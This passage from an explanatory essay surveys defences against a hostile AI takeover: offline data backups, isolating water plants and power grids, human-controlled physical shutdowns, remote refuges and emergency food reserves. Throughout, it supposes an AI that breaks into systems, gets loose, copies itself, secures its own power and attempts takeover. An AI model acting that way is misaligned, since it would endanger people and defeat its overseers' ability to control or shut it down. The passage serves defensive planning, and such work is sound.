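Data is the easiest thing to protect because it can be stored on an unplugged drive. An AI cannot operate that drive remotely and would have to get a person to fetch or destroy it. Owners can keep several copies in different places, including old ones in case the newest contain dormant malware, and use write-once discs. They also need a clean computer that can read the copies, and the programs and manuals to rebuild everything else. With these precautions, an air gap could preserve medical records, scientific knowledge or a company's directory even if nearly every connected computer were lost.

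Essential services are harder to protect through isolation because they have to keep working. An isolated water plant can run its pumps from a local control room, and staff can operate some equipment by hand. An air gap would stop an AI from opening valves over the internet. But the plant still needs electricity, chemicals, spare parts and workers who can get to it, and its suppliers may depend on connected computers. Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital infrastructure for even a few days could badly disrupt supply chains.

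A service is therefore only as independent as the things it relies on. Isolating one substation achieves little if the power stations that feed it are online. Isolating a whole regional grid, with its control rooms, fuel stores and repair crews, would achieve much more, though engineers would lose the remote monitoring that makes the grid cheaper to run. Gruetzemacher also recommends that large power systems have a human-controlled physical shutdown that no cyberattack can bypass, and that restarting them require two people present. These measures would let operators regain control of a system that an AI had got into.

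Keeping people alive depends least on computers. People need food, water, warmth, medicine and protection from anyone or anything trying to kill them. An air gap helps indirectly by protecting the pumps and power stations people rely on, but it cannot stop a drone or an engineered virus. The remote islands that Turchin and Green favour would keep people alive more reliably, because their residents could live without much technology. But remoteness would be a weak defence against an AI that attacked with aircraft or missiles.

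Preparing for a long period without networks could help even people who live nowhere near a refuge. A government may hesitate to shut down the internet or the power grid if it expects millions of its citizens to die as a result. Gruetzemacher argues that food reserves, medical supplies and backup power would make leaders more willing to act in time, but finds that no country has acted on the existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on prevention, including better security for model weights to keep dangerous models from getting loose.

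Gruetzemacher also hopes that good preparation would deter an AI from attempting a takeover, since it would be less sure of winning. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* doubts that deterrence would work on an AI that could copy itself and secure its own power supply, because threats of punishment might not matter to it. Even if that is right, food stores and manual controls would be worth having because they would keep people alive.
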